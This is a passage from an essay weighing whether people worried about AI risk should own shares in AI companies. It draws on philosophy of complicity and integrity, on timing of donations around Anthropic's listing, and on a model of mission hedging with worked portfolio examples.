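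Even the direction of the effect is uncertain. Money that goes to an unusually careful developer could reduce the danger by helping it take business from a careless one. A reader who thinks the money is as likely to reduce the danger as to increase it should put the expected harm near zero.

A sceptic might instead say that the purchase only makes AI arrive a moment sooner. The five firms together spend about $24,000 a second, so $570 buys something they would otherwise have bought about a fortieth of a second later. Nefsky, in *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, describes Budolfson's similar argument about driving. He argues that so many other people burn fuel that, without any one car trip, the world would cross any dangerous level of emissions only imperceptibly later.

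But even a moment of life can add up if everyone loses it. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that AI kills everyone, and the purchase makes this happen a fortieth of a second sooner. No victim would notice the loss, just as none of Glover's villagers noticed a missing bean. Across 8.2 billion people, it totals about six years of life, or 1.2 expected years at a 20 percent chance of extinction. The 0.06 expected deaths in the table come to about 2.5 years, assuming perhaps 40 years of remaining life each, so the sceptic's version reduces the harm by only about half. On that version, the purchase also has a benefit, because if AI goes well, its cures and inventions arrive a fortieth of a second sooner.

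The philosopher John Broome responded to Budolfson that the atmosphere is chaotic, so a tiny difference in timing could cause a storm. Nefsky replies that it could just as easily prevent one, so the chances cancel out. The same is true of some effects of buying shares. A purchase might, through a long chain of accidents, lead a brilliant engineer to join one AI company instead of another. But nobody has reason to expect this to make things worse rather than better, so an estimate of expected harm should leave such accidents out.

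### Two drivers and two investors

Nefsky has a different objection to judging these acts by expected harm, based on two imagined drivers. Ms. Lavish heats an indoor swimming pool, flies away for weekends and takes her large car out for fun most Sundays. Ms. Green lives in a tiny flat, hardly ever flies and occasionally drives her grandmother's old Toyota to the woods to hike. One of Green's drives could easily produce as much carbon dioxide as one of Lavish's and give as much pleasure. If expected harm determines whether a drive is wrong, then either both drives are wrong or both are permissible, and Nefsky thinks neither answer is plausible.

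The same difficulty arises with investors. If AI companies make up 35 percent of the market, a researcher with $10,000 in an index fund owns $3,500 of AI shares. A colleague who deliberately bought $3,500 of the same shares has roughly the same effect on the companies. People who think the colleague did something worse need a reason other than expected harm.

### Taking part without making a difference

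Christopher Kutz's *Complicity* (2000) argues that a person can be complicit in a harm even if their contribution made no difference to it. Its central example is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945. So many crews took part that the city would have burned in much the same way without any one of them. Kutz still holds each airman accountable, because each intentionally did his part in the raid. On this account, complicity depends on a participatory intention, which is an intention to do one's part in a joint project.

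An engineer who trains an AI model has such an intention even if they have doubts about the project, just as a reluctant airman still intends to bomb his target. An investor in a funding round usually has it too, because the company asks for money to carry out a plan and the investor supplies it. Someone who buys Nvidia shares from another investor usually doesn't. They want the price to rise, but they aren't trying to help Nvidia make chips, any more than someone who bets on a football team is trying to help it score.

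A critic could reply that, unlike someone who bets on a team, a shareholder owns part of the company, and its directors work for the shareholders. Like a landlord who collects rent from an illegal business, the shareholder can't avoid blame by saying that someone else runs it. But a landlord can evict the tenant, whereas an ordinary shareholder in Anthropic can't outvote its co-founders, and one in Nvidia has far too few votes to change its plans. These shareholders do share in the profits, but benefiting from what a company does is a different charge from taking part in it.

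Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, doubts that participation can explain much by itself. She uses another of Parfit's cases, in which ten thousand people can each pour a pint of water into a cart that will carry it to ten thousand thirsty men in the desert. One pint gives each man about one extra drop. If someone asks why they should pour in their pint when it won't help, "you would be doing your part" is not much of an answer. Pouring it in seems to be part of the rescue only if it helps. If it counts because it expresses concern, the person could keep the water and express concern by holding up a banner instead.

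Her objection also makes it hard to condemn a passive shareholder. If buying shares from another investor does nothing for the company, it's unclear why the purchase counts as part of the company's project. If owning the shares is wrong because it expresses support, the shareholder could express the opposite by publicly criticising the company.

A definition of participation can also be broad enough to include people who are trying to stop the harm. In one of Nefsky's examples, two villains are raising the water in a canal to drown a man, and a passer-by gets in to rescue him. The rescuer's body raises the water by a tiny, harmless amount, but that doesn't make them a participant in the murder. A campaigner who buys $2,000 of shares to submit a shareholder proposal is in much the same position.

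Nefsky thinks an act can help bring something about without making the difference. This view fits Anthropic's early investors quite well. In 2021 the company might have failed or stayed small if too few people had invested. Each investor helped prevent that, even if somebody else would probably have taken their place. The view fits investors in the listing much less well, since they asked for nearly seven times as many shares as were available.

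### How closely the harm is tied to the product

Budolfson, in *The Inefficacy Objection to Deontology*, points out that a simple ban on complicity would forbid buying almost anything, because oil companies routinely do serious wrong and nearly every product depends on oil for transport. He quotes Chiara Lepora and Bob Goodin, who distinguish collaborating in a wrong from condoning it, and conspiring from conniving (turning a blind eye). An engineer at an AI company might collaborate. A shareholder who keeps quiet about a danger to protect the share price connives, but one who publicly criticizes the company may neither collaborate nor connive.

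Budolfson proposes that complicity is worse when the harm is more essential to the product. He imagines a skin cream that contains a substance obtained by killing innocent people, with one victim for every 100,000 bottles. A second cream contains no such substance, but its suppliers and the oil companies that fuel its transport do as much harm in total. He thinks buying the first cream is worse, even if one purchase makes no difference to anyone's suffering. Avocados sold by violent criminals are more like the second cream, because avocados can be grown without crime.

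This test gives very different results for different AI companies. A chip maker could sell its chips for weaker and safer systems, so the danger isn't essential to the product. A developer that plans to stay ahead through recursive self-improvement is closer to the case of the first skin cream, at least if critics are right that nobody knows how to do this safely. The two cases still differ, because with a safe method the developer would have much the same product to sell, whereas the cream can't exist without its victims.

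An obvious weakness of the test is that people can disagree about how to describe the product. Making "useful software" doesn't require any risk of extinction, but making "the most powerful system anyone has built, released before the competition" might. Still, the test gives a better reason than expected harm does for treating choosing shares in a frontier developer differently from holding a fund that happens to contain them.

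### George the chemist

In Bernard Williams's 1973 example, George is a chemist who is easy to replace. He has a family to support and has trouble finding work. An older colleague offers to get him a job researching chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. If he refuses, the job will go to another chemist who has no such scruples and will do the research more enthusiastically. If we judge by consequences, George should take the job, because his family would gain and the research would go more slowly.

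Williams thought this reasoning ignored George's integrity, meaning the connection between what people do and the commitments that matter most to them. If George followed the reasoning, he would have to treat his opposition to these weapons as one more preference to add up. Many people think he has a strong reason to refuse even though the weapons research will continue without him.

A shareholder is even easier to replace than George, because every share belongs to somebody. The next owner may also care less about safety, as George's rival did. But holding shares doesn't occupy a person's working life, so it usually threatens their integrity less. Coxon's job was more like George's, because he did pretraining work that others would presumably continue, at a company he came to believe was gambling with people's lives.

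Integrity still gives some shareholders a reason to sell. A researcher who spends every day trying to slow AI down may reasonably find it intolerable that their savings grow fastest when it speeds up. Another may think of the shares as a pension and never look at them. Because the reason depends on a person's own commitments, it can justify the first researcher's decision to sell without showing that the second must sell too.

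Nefsky treats George's case differently from the water cart case because the harm in George's case will happen whatever he does, while the outcome in the water cart case is still open. Most AI safety researchers think the outcome of AI is open too, or they would have little reason to do their jobs. Even if they are nearly certain that somebody else would otherwise own their shares, it doesn't follow that dangerous AI will arrive whatever investors, engineers and voters do.

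### Profiting from what others do

One participant in *Ethical AI investments?* saw little reason to sell AI shares if only consequences matter, but still thought there was something wrong with choosing to profit from actions that might destroy humanity. They thought consequentialist ethics didn't capture this wrong well.

Plenty of people make money from misfortune without doing anything wrong. An undertaker has more work in an epidemic, and a fire insurer would have no customers if houses never burned. Both earn their money by helping the people affected. The insurer also has a financial reason to want fewer fires, because it pays for the damage. The undertaker has no such reason to want fewer deaths, but nobody would object unless the undertaker hoped for an epidemic or campaigned against a vaccine.

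A climate donor who owns oil shares gains from the activity that the donations are meant to oppose, because the dividends come from selling the oil that does the damage. The donor's good intentions don't change where the money comes from. The owner of AI shares is in the same position, and critics who make the comparison with oil are right about this.

The comparison works less well in other respects. Burning a barrel of oil releases a predictable amount of carbon dioxide, so an oil company does more damage the more it sells. An AI company's current products may do little harm while its next one puts everyone in danger. Oil shareholders can also enjoy their profits while other people suffer from a hotter climate, whereas AI shareholders can enjoy profits from risking other people's lives only if humanity survives.

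That is more like winning a bet that a drunk driver will get home in record time. The driver did wrong even though nobody got hurt. The bettor did something distasteful, but if the driver never heard about the bet, it is hard to say whom the bettor wronged.

Philosophers who write about investing have had trouble finding a rule that covers such cases. William Irvine's *The Ethics of Investing* (1987) examines several principles that might explain why it is wrong to invest in a company that does wrong, including the idea that investors enable the company to act. If investing is wrong because it enables the company, making a profit does not strengthen the claim that an investor contributed to the wrong. A ban on owning any shares in such a company would be too strict, because it would also forbid buying shares to reform the company.

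In his 2008 book *The Ethics of Investing: Making Money or Making a Difference?*, Joakim Sandberg was sceptical that avoiding a company's shares does much to change what the company does. Investors who care about results may therefore have to do something more demanding than avoid shares in bad companies.

Receiving a profit plausibly isn't wrong if doing so caused no harm, but keeping it may be. A person who innocently inherits a stolen painting should return it. Everyone the companies put at risk has a claim on the profits from dangerous AI. A shareholder can't repay eight billion people individually, but can spend the money on making them safer. If Coxon keeps his promise to give the full value of his OpenAI shares to AI safety organisations, he will have answered the charge of wrongly keeping the profit about as well as anyone could. He won't have answered a charge of taking part in putting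 people at risk, just as an airman who bombed Dresden couldn't make up for it by giving away his wages.

### If everyone did the same

The participant who compared holding AI shares with voting for Hitler wanted investors to think about more than their own trades. One traditional way to do this is to ask what would happen if everyone did the same. Budolfson shows why relying on this question can be a mistake when other people won't cooperate. In a stampede, it would be best if everybody stopped, but a person who stops alone gets trampled and saves nobody. An investor who sells alone isn't in danger, but may give up money that could have done some good while AI development continues as before.

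He makes a related point by comparing two charities. One does more good per dollar on average, but its budget is so large that another donation would change nothing. The other does slightly less good on average but would pass the whole donation to people who need it. The donor should choose the second. By the same reasoning, an investor can't infer the effect of one more purchase from the average effect of everyone's AI shares.

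Another argument is that similar people's decisions are linked. If two people reason exactly alike, each can expect the other to make the same choice, so both should choose whatever would be best if they both chose it. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this superrationality. The participant who estimated the effect of selling $300,000 of Microsoft shares did not accept this argument as a reason to multiply that effect severalfold.

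One investor's decision is probably poor evidence of what others will do, because investors who fear AI disagree about how soon it will become dangerous, how to reduce the danger and how much money their families need. Even if they all decided alike, their combined cost would grow along with their combined effect. The verdict would change only if the group could do something its members couldn't do separately, such as push a company past a threshold or deny it the endorsement of nearly everyone who works on AI safety.

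The reply that each person decides only for themselves is true of an ordinary saver, but not of everyone. The head of a charitable foundation decides for its whole endowment. A well-known researcher who publishes their portfolio may influence thousands of readers, and employees can agree among themselves to sell.

Kagan notes that when people have no such agreement, it isn't obvious how a duty of the group becomes a duty of one member, since each can say "I am not the group". Someone who believes that AI safety researchers should collectively refuse to own AI shares has a better reason to help organise the refusal than to act as though it had already happened.

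### Knowing about the danger

Suppose two people each own 100 Nvidia shares. One thinks AI is perfectly safe, and the other thinks it has a 20 percent chance of killing everyone. The shares have the same effect on Nvidia whoever owns them, so both holdings contribute equally to any danger. But the owners may deserve different amounts of blame. If the shares add to the danger, the worried owner knowingly puts other people at risk, while the other has made a mistake, perhaps an honest one.

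It would be strange if people could make their investments innocent by refusing to read about AI. An owner who believes AI could cause extinction loses the excuse of ignorance, but the belief doesn't make the holding any more harmful. That belief may even lead to a better result, since somebody who fears extinction is more likely to spend the profits on preventing it.

The owner's beliefs about the shares also matter. Somebody who thinks AI might kill everyone, but has good evidence that their own shares don't help the company, isn't being reckless by owning them. The evidence has to be good, though, because this is a very convenient belief for a shareholder.

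Index funds are the easiest case to defend. Their owners didn't choose the AI companies and would own the same fund if those companies were a tenth of the size. In Budolfson's terms, the danger isn't essential to the product, because a fund that tracks the whole market doesn't need any company in it to risk extinction. This defence gets weaker as AI companies make up more of the market. A researcher who knows that a third of the fund is in AI can hardly call that investment accidental, particularly if a similar fund without those companies is available at little cost.

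Nefsky answers the problem of the two drivers by arguing that duties like these are imperfect, meaning that they require people to do enough overall but don't forbid each particular act. Ms. Green can drive to the woods because she does so much else to keep her emissions low, while Ms. Lavish makes no effort. On this view, an AI safety researcher with an ordinary pension fund does little wrong. A person who expects AI to threaten everyone, puts most of their savings into companies that need cash to build it, and does nothing to reduce the danger is much more to blame.

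## What money can do as dangerous AI approaches

The first half of premise 4 is that money will do much good in a critical period. The amounts that researchers keep are very different from the amounts they give away.

### What a researcher's own money buys

Savings let a researcher resign from an AI company, criticise it in public, or work on a problem nobody will pay them to study. How much they need depends mainly on how they live. In the comments on *Reasons to sell frontier lab equity to donate now*, an online essay from before Anthropic's listing, one person said they had stopped working on AI safety because much of the nonprofit work paid less than $120,000 a year. They had expensive health problems and wanted to raise children in San Francisco, so they and their partner needed at least $350,000 a year. A grantmaker replied that many competent people would gladly do the work for under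 $50,000. One of their grantees had lived on $2,000 a year. Another, on a six-month grant of £10,000, had produced what was then the third most upvoted research on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research.

The table's low and high cases are $50,000 and $350,000 a year. The legal costs are guesses, and the computing costs are based on an assumed rental price of $3 an hour for a high-end chip. The last row uses the common rule of thumb that people can live on 4 percent of their investments each year.

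| Use | Frugal single researcher | Family in San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| Two years without pay | $100,000 | $700,000 |
| Legal advice, or a lawsuit | $20,000 | $500,000 |
| Eight AI chips, rented for a year | $210,000 | $210,000 |
| Living without wages indefinitely | $1.25 million | $8.75 million |

The first three rows come to about $330,000 for the frugal researcher and $1.4 million for the family. With that much, they could leave a job, pay a lawyer and run experiments through a two-year critical period. For someone who expects AI to take over their work for good, the last row replaces the first, and the totals rise to about $1.5 million and $9.5 million. Wealth beyond that adds comfort but little freedom, and it doesn't buy serious computing power. Eight chips are enough for small experiments, but Anthropic has committed more than four million times their cost to computing and infrastructure.

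Some employees of AI companies passed these sums long ago. In 2025 Anthropic offered to buy back up to a fifth of the shares of anyone who had worked there for two years, with a limit of $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. An employee who sold a fifth of their shares for exactly $2 million still had $8 million in shares. Based on the past prices in Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret*, those remaining shares were worth about $118 million at the listing.

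The personal version of premise 4 therefore works best for people who own very little. If a junior researcher's $20,000 in AI shares grows tenfold, the resulting $200,000 pays for four years of frugal living. A tenfold gain wouldn't make the employee with $118 million any freer to resign. But the junior researcher can also least afford to lose the $20,000, and savings meant for resigning must be available when the researcher resigns.

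### Reasons to give later

Wealth beyond those sums can reduce the danger only if its owner spends it on other people's work. In *When should an effective altruist donate*, the philosopher MacAskill asks whether a donor would do more good by investing the money to give more later, or even by borrowing to give more now.

MacAskill now leans heavily towards the view that large donors worried about AI should wait to give. Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* responds to a draft in which he estimated that such a donor might give away only 5 percent of their philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Manifund, a platform for funding AI safety and other projects, suggests 30 to 50 percent, though it would receive some of that money. According to Manifund, MacAskill expects AI investments to earn very high returns, and AI systems that can replace human workers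 to make each donated dollar achieve more. He still supports spending perhaps a few hundred million dollars a year on good opportunities now, particularly those that prepare donors to give more later.

The argument about AI workers could be very strong. Suppose a safety project needs ten researchers for two years at $200,000 each per year, a total of $4 million. If AI systems can later do the same work for $100,000, a dollar will buy 40 times as much research. But at that price AI companies and governments could easily pay for the project too, so the donor may be funding work that would have been done anyway. A developer could also keep its best systems for itself. Somebody who fears misaligned AI also has an obvious reason not to rely on AI systems to check other AI systems. Manifund thinks that giving AI systems hundreds of billions of dollars to solve the problem sounds like letting AI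 take over.

Waiting also gives donors time to learn. One person who replied to *Reasons to sell frontier lab equity to donate now* had put much of their wealth into a donor-advised fund, an account that gives the donor an immediate tax break and later pays charities the donor recommends. A year later, they thought the best opportunities weren't charities, but they couldn't get the money back.

Another participant illustrated this with invented numbers. If a dollar for their favourite project now is worth as much to them as $1.70 for the same project in a year, they would wait only for a return above 70 percent. But they may find a better project in the meantime. If $1.40 that they can spend on anything is as good as $1.70 tied to the old favourite, a return of 40 percent is enough, though few investments reliably earn even that. Others replied that donors learn mostly by funding things and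 seeing what happens. Having to choose a recipient might have led the owner of the donor-advised fund to notice political work a year earlier.

Political opportunities may also arise suddenly. After a serious AI accident, lawmakers might be willing to pass rules they had ignored for years, and a donor with cash could pay for a campaign at once. *Reasons to sell frontier lab equity to donate now* uses the same scenario to argue for giving early, because a campaign needs staff and relationships with lawmakers before the accident. It adds that once voters care about AI as much as they do about inflation, politicians will follow them and donors will matter less. Donors could act on both arguments by funding the organisations now and keeping some money for emergencies.

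### Reasons to give now

Training researchers and building institutions takes years, and money can't always shorten that. Suppose an organisation starts with a budget of $1 million and doubles it every year. After three years its budget is $8 million, but if it had started a year later, its budget would be only $4 million by then. *Reasons to sell frontier lab equity to donate now* compares this growth to the growth of an investment. The comparison overstates the value of donating early a bit, because the organisation's later budgets come from other donors, who might have spent the money on something nearly as good.

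Early political work can have similar effects. One of the essay's examples is the US Civil Rights Act of 1957, a limited law that set precedents for the much stronger acts of 1964 and 1965. Opponents of AI regulation also own AI shares, according to the essay. If those shares rise tenfold, both they and safety donors who own the shares will have ten times as much to spend on politics.

Donors who give late may also have trouble finding useful work to fund. One commenter expected that any project with a clear case would get funding, so the future limit would be attention to important projects that are hard to explain. Another suggested doubling the pay of people already in the field. That could attract talent from AI companies, but the grantmaker pointed out that the money for one high salary could support many frugal researchers.

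Sceptics in the same discussion doubted that money was the limit even then. One thought that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, could already spend ten times as much but was held back by caution and difficulty in expanding its grant-making. Later figures partly support this. Coefficient's technical AI safety grants grew from $40 million in 2024 to more than $140 million in 2025 as it tripled the staff who make them, and its staff judged that the good done per dollar stayed about the same. The field evidently still had worthwhile projects but too few people who could recognise them, and Coefficient still had only three grant investigators on that team in late 2025. When safety researchers fund colleagues directly, they provide some of the judgement needed to choose projects as well as the money.

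### How much money is coming

*Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press report published by KSL, values the co-founders' promise to give away 80 percent of their shares at $112 billion. The other estimates in the table come from TechCrunch, as reported by UA.News in *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*.

| Source | Estimated value | What it depends on |
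|---|---|---|
| Seven co-founders | $112 billion | Their continued willingness |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $80 billion | Anthropic's choice of causes |
| Anthropic's matching of staff donations | $53 billion | Staff keeping their pledges |
| Anthropic's staff | $23 billion | The same |

For comparison, Coefficient Giving has directed a little over $8 billion to all its causes since 2014.

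Every figure in the table also depends on the share price. Early in 2026, when investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* put the founders' pledges at $37.8 billion. The $112 billion figure uses the listing price. The same shares were worth about $100 billion at the price on 25 November and $170 billion at the close on 4 December.

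Much of the money will go to other causes. The Public Benefit Fund's first commitment was $200 million to study how AI affects workers. Charities for poverty and animal welfare also expect a share of the staff's donations. Most staff can't sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027.

### What one more dollar adds

A donation helps a charity more now than later if the charity will soon have far more money. Transformer reports that Jeff Kaufman, a director at the biosecurity group SecureBio, reasoned this way in December 2025 about Anthropic's expected wealth. In his example, other donors give a charity $1 million this year and $10 million next year. A $100,000 donation would make up 9 percent of the charity's budget this year but only 1 percent next year.

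A rough model shows how much AI shares would have to grow to make up for this. It assumes AI safety work receives $500 million this year. The founders' pledges, the staff's pledges and the matching come to $188 billion, if none of them overlap. The "steep" column assumes that an extra dollar does half as much good each time the field's budget doubles. The "gentle" column assumes this happens each time the budget quadruples.

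| Pledged money that reaches AI safety | Field's yearly budget | Growth needed, steep | Growth needed, gentle |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.5 billion | None | None |
| A tenth, over ten years | $2.4 billion | 4.8 times | 2.2 times |
| Half, over five years | $19.3 billion | 39 times | 6.2 times |

These figures use the pledged shares' current value. If a saver's AI shares rise fivefold, the pledged shares will probably rise a lot too. If they also rose fivefold, the middle row's budget would be $9.9 billion, about 20 times what it is now. Under the steep assumption, the saver could never catch up, however far the shares rose. Under the gentle assumption, the saver's shares would have to rise fourfold, instead of 2.2 times, to catch up.

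Manifund makes the same point with larger numbers. A donor who gives $1 billion now might provide half of a year's funding. If the donor waits until AI shares have risen tenfold, the $100 billion a year that Manifund expects would become $1 trillion, and the donor's $10 billion would be 1 percent of it.

The model leaves out the main reason for waiting, which is that money may do much more good in a critical period. If the same budget would do ten times as much good then, waiting is better in the middle row even on the steep assumption. Nobody has measured this multiplier, and people who estimate it differently mostly disagree about AI labour and political opportunities. They also disagree about when the period starts. One commenter on *Reasons to sell frontier lab equity to donate now* thought the field was already in the endgame. If so, premise 4 is a reason to sell AI shares and spend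 the money.

### Research or politics

Some people who fear AI think technical safety research isn't worth funding at any time. *Where I am donating in 2024* puts a "disturbingly high probability" on researchers failing to solve alignment before superintelligent AI arrives, and favours policy work, especially campaigns to slow or pause AI. Its sequel, *Where I Am Donating in 2025*, adds that policy work gets much less attention than technical research. One LessWrong contributor argued that alignment research had made matters slightly worse because researchers published ideas that also help build more capable systems. He didn't object to funding public warnings or lobbying.

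An investor who agrees with any of these critics would be making a mistake by saving money for research in the critical period, because that research would have even less time to succeed. If the research is harmful, the investor first helps the companies slightly and then spends the profits making things worse. The investor would have to defend investing as a way to fund political spending instead, and much of that spending has to come early.

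*Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, by an organiser of the campaign group PauseAI, argues that technical safety work will become meaningful only after a pause in AI development. If so, money for research would be worth saving until then, but AI shares would be a poor way to save it, because a pause would probably lower their price.

The sceptics may undervalue research. *Stop donating to AI safety research*, a 2026 post, rightly argues that without laws, companies can ignore any safety method that slows them down. But lawmakers can't require a good safety test until somebody has invented one. It is uncertain whether more research would come in time, and past grants offer little evidence either way.

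The claim that advocacy is short of money has better support. *Stop donating to AI safety research* compares the more than $100 million the AI industry spent lobbying the American government in 2025 with the $310,000 spent by the Center for AI Safety's political arm, which it calls the largest of its kind. This exaggerates the gap by comparing an industry with one group. *Reasons to sell frontier lab equity to donate now* estimated that safety advocates spent about $10 million a year to influence American policy, so the industry outspent them by perhaps ten to one rather than 300 to one. In the comments, a reader pointed out several large policy grants from Coefficient Giving that the post had missed. Another said that advocacy charities, as well as lobbying groups, were short of money. A third had five or six years of experience in lobbying and similar work but could find no AI safety job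 to apply for, which suggests that money was scarcer than people, at least in Britain.

American law helps explain the shortage. Donors can deduct gifts to charities from their taxable income, but charities may do only limited lobbying and can't support candidates. Social welfare organisations can lobby without limit, but gifts to them aren't deductible. In one of the post's examples, a donor who gives $1 million to a charity is only about $659,000 poorer after tax. Lobbying is therefore the better use of money if a dollar spent on it does at least 1.5 times as much good as a dollar given to a charity.

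Anthropic's early employees would find lobbying much harder to justify. Under its matching plan, the company adds three shares for each one they donate to charity, so a dollar of lobbying would have to do at least four times as much good as a dollar of charity, even before tax. The Public Benefit Fund can't pay for lobbying or political contributions, according to The News' *Anthropic pledges 5% of shares to new public benefit fund*. There is therefore a strong reason to put most of the expected money into research and other charitable work.

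A researcher with no such match can add more by giving to advocacy, where even small gifts may help. In the 2025 list *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors*, the Secure AI Project asks individuals to give any amount because their gifts would show that it has broad support. Some groups are less interested in small donors. ControlAI, which campaigns to prevent extinction, was accepting only gifts of $100,000 or more in 2026.

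### Whether people give what they promise

All of this assumes that shareholders will donate. Canelakes (2026) points out in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that the founders' pledge is voluntary and can be revoked. KSL quotes Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, who says that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". But some early investors have gone beyond promises. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, the couple behind Coefficient Giving, moved their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit in 2025.

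Anthropic's staff have also donated shares. Protos reports that the company recorded a $2 billion cost for matching their August 2026 donations with about 28 million shares. Anthropic gives three shares for each one donated by early staff and one for each donated by later staff, so staff must have donated between 9 million and 28 million shares, worth roughly $0.7 billion to $2 billion. That is 3 to 9 percent of what TechCrunch estimates they may have pledged, and they donated it during a period when they could sell or give away only some of their shares.

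Other promises are harder to interpret. Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*, citing the Financial Times, reports that more than 60 current and former Anthropic employees have promised at least 10 percent of their income to charity through Giving What We Can, which collects such pledges. That is a small number for a company of Anthropic's size, though people can give generously without signing a pledge.

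Even a completed donation may not reach anyone for years. American donor-advised funds held more than $326 billion in 2024, and over a third of the accounts make no grants in any given year.

An investor who plans to donate later should also allow for the chance that they will change their mind. If there is a 10 percent chance each year that they will decide to keep the money, the chance that they still intend to give it after five years is 59 percent. Their shares would have to grow by about 70 percent to make up for that. *Give Later*, by the economist Vivalt, favours spending donations in the future but paying them into a fund now, partly because donors may change their minds.

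People who plan to donate later can lose the money as well as the intention to give. In 2022, some people left their jobs to start AI safety organisations with FTX funding, which disappeared within months when the exchange collapsed. Employees can reduce this risk by giving before their shares can be sold. Manifund's *Proposal Anthropic equity swap* (2025) suggested that an outside donor pay a charity immediately in exchange for an employee's financial interest in Anthropic shares. By April 2025, Anthropic had shown little interest in the proposal.

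A binding pledge is another solution. One Anthropic employee described a legal commitment to give half of their shares to charities, the most that the company would match, and said they expected to donate most of the rest. The commitment makes the gift much more reliable, but the money can go only to charities, as with a donor-advised fund. A shareholder who wants to pay for lobbying in the critical period can usually rely only on their own promise to do so.

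## Holding AI shares so that money arrives when it is needed

The second half of premise 4 is that AI shares supply money in a critical period. Any savings would supply some, so the claim has to be that AI shares will be worth more than other investments when dangerous AI is close, and that this advantage justifies having less money if AI progress is slow. This strategy is called mission hedging, which means holding assets that rise in value when the problem one wants to solve gets worse.

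### A charity that buys tobacco shares

The economist Brigitte Roth Tran built the first formal model of the strategy. In *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* (2017), she asked how much an endowment should invest in a company whose business it opposes. She had already used the name in a 2015 draft, and an economics journal published the final version in 2019.

The American Economic Association's *Mission insurance* (2019) gives the example of a foundation that fights smoking and owns tobacco shares. If a tobacco company gets advertising laws weakened, more people will smoke, but the shares will rise and the foundation can spend the gain on its work against smoking. If the company goes out of business, the foundation loses money, but it no longer needs that money.

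In Roth Tran's model, an endowment chooses its investments, and then a shock changes both their value and the amount of harm in the world. The endowment spends everything it has on reducing the harm. Moving a little money from asset *k* to asset *j* is worthwhile if

Cov(*U*, *r*ⱼ − *r*ₖ) + E[*U*] × E[*r*ⱼ − *r*ₖ] > 0

where *r* is an asset's return and *U* is how much good an extra dollar does. The first term is positive if asset *j* beats asset *k* mainly in situations where money does a lot of good. The second is the difference between their expected returns, multiplied by the average good that a dollar does. An endowment can therefore gain by accepting a lower return from an asset that pays at the right time, but only up to a point.

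The first term depends on money doing more good when the problem is worse. Roth Tran gives two reasons why it might. Each extra bit of harm may be worse than the last, as when a species loses the final piece of its habitat. Or a given sum may solve a fixed fraction of the problem. For example, an advertising campaign that persuades one smoker in fifty to quit helps more people when more people smoke.

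A fuller version of the model includes critics' concerns about such investments: losing donations, helping the company, and finding it distasteful to own. Roth Tran concludes that each endowment has to weigh these for itself. She found that 64 percent of American private foundations received no donations in 2011 and so had none to lose, but an AI safety charity that depends on donations could lose some. She also told the American Economic Association that she wasn't arguing against divestment in general. A university has no single problem to hedge against, and neither does a donor who may switch from AI to global poverty next year.

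Hauke Hillebrandt applied the idea to AI and other causes in an online essay. His example is a $1 million climate endowment facing two equally likely futures. In the mild one, oil shares earn $10,000 and each $1,000 spent on climate work buys 10 years of healthy life. In the severe one, the shares earn $60,000 and each $1,000 buys 100 years. A diversified fund earns $50,000 in both. On average, the oil shares earn 30 percent less than the fund but buy 3,050 years of healthy life instead of 2,750. With these earnings, the oil shares are the better choice only if money does more than four times as much good in the severe future as in the mild one.

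Hillebrandt set two conditions. The investment must not help the company much, which rules out funding a harmful start-up. It should also be in the companies that cause the problem, because an asset whose price merely tends to move with the problem is less reliable. He extended the idea to careers, where the hedge doesn't depend on share prices. Someone might join a leading AI company so that they could raise the alarm if it came close to building something dangerous.

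Pension funds do something similar with more reliable assets, as Institutional Investor's *Why Endowments and Foundations Should Invest in Bad Companies* points out. A fund that owes fixed pensions can buy long-term bonds, which gain value when interest rates fall and the pensions become more expensive to fund. Interest rates drive both changes, whereas AI shares are tied much more loosely to the danger from AI.

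### How much a donor should hold

A donor can choose a portfolio by adding up, over all the possible outcomes,

probability × usefulness of money × utility of wealth

and picking the portfolio with the highest total. The invented example from earlier shows how this works. AI shares turn $1 into $10 if progress is fast and $0.80 if it is slow, while an index fund turns it into $4 or $1.80.

The worried saver in that example counted only the 30 percent chance that progress is fast and people survive. A donor trying to prevent extinction should count the whole 50 percent chance of fast progress, because the donor spends the money before anyone knows whether extinction will follow. That spending can be worthwhile even though it might fail.

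Suppose money is *m* times as useful if progress is fast as if it is slow. With logarithmic utility, the best fraction *a* to put in AI shares maximises

0.5 × *m* × ln(4 + 6*a*) + 0.5 × ln(1.8 − *a*)

The answer is *a* = (10.8*m* − 4)/(6*m* + 6), or 0 if that is negative and 1 if it is above 1. It is about 16 percent if *m* is 0.5, 57 percent if *m* is 1, and 98 percent if *m* is 2. The self-interested saver's answer of 26 percent matches that of a donor with an *m* of 0.6, because the saver in effect ignores two-fifths of the fast cases.

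Nobody knows *m* to within a factor of four. It could be high if AI workers make research cheap or an accident opens a political opportunity, and low if other donors are already rich or it is too late to build anything. The next table shows what each of the three portfolios is worth to the donor for different values of *m*. Each figure is the change in starting wealth that would be worth as much to the donor as holding that portfolio instead of only the index fund.

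| Share in AI | Money half as useful (*m* = 0.5) | Equally useful (*m* = 1) | Twice as useful (*m* = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | +1% | +6% | +12% |
| 57% | −5% | +13% | +33% |
| 98% | −20% | +6% | +41% |

A donor who is unsure about *m* would do reasonably well with the middle portfolio. Putting nearly everything in AI shares on a guess that *m* is 2 could be as bad as losing a fifth of the money at the start.

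### A hedge or a bargain

Most of these gains come from the high average return the example assumes for AI shares, not from hedging. On average, AI shares turn $1 into $5.40, compared with $2.90 for the index fund. If *m* is 1, money is equally useful whether progress is fast or slow, so there is nothing to hedge, yet the donor still puts 57 percent in AI shares.

People who recommend mission hedging often mix up two reasons for buying AI shares. One is that money will be more useful if AI advances quickly. The other is that investors underrate AI, so the shares are underpriced. The second is an ordinary reason to buy shares, and it applies equally well whatever the buyer plans to do with the profits.

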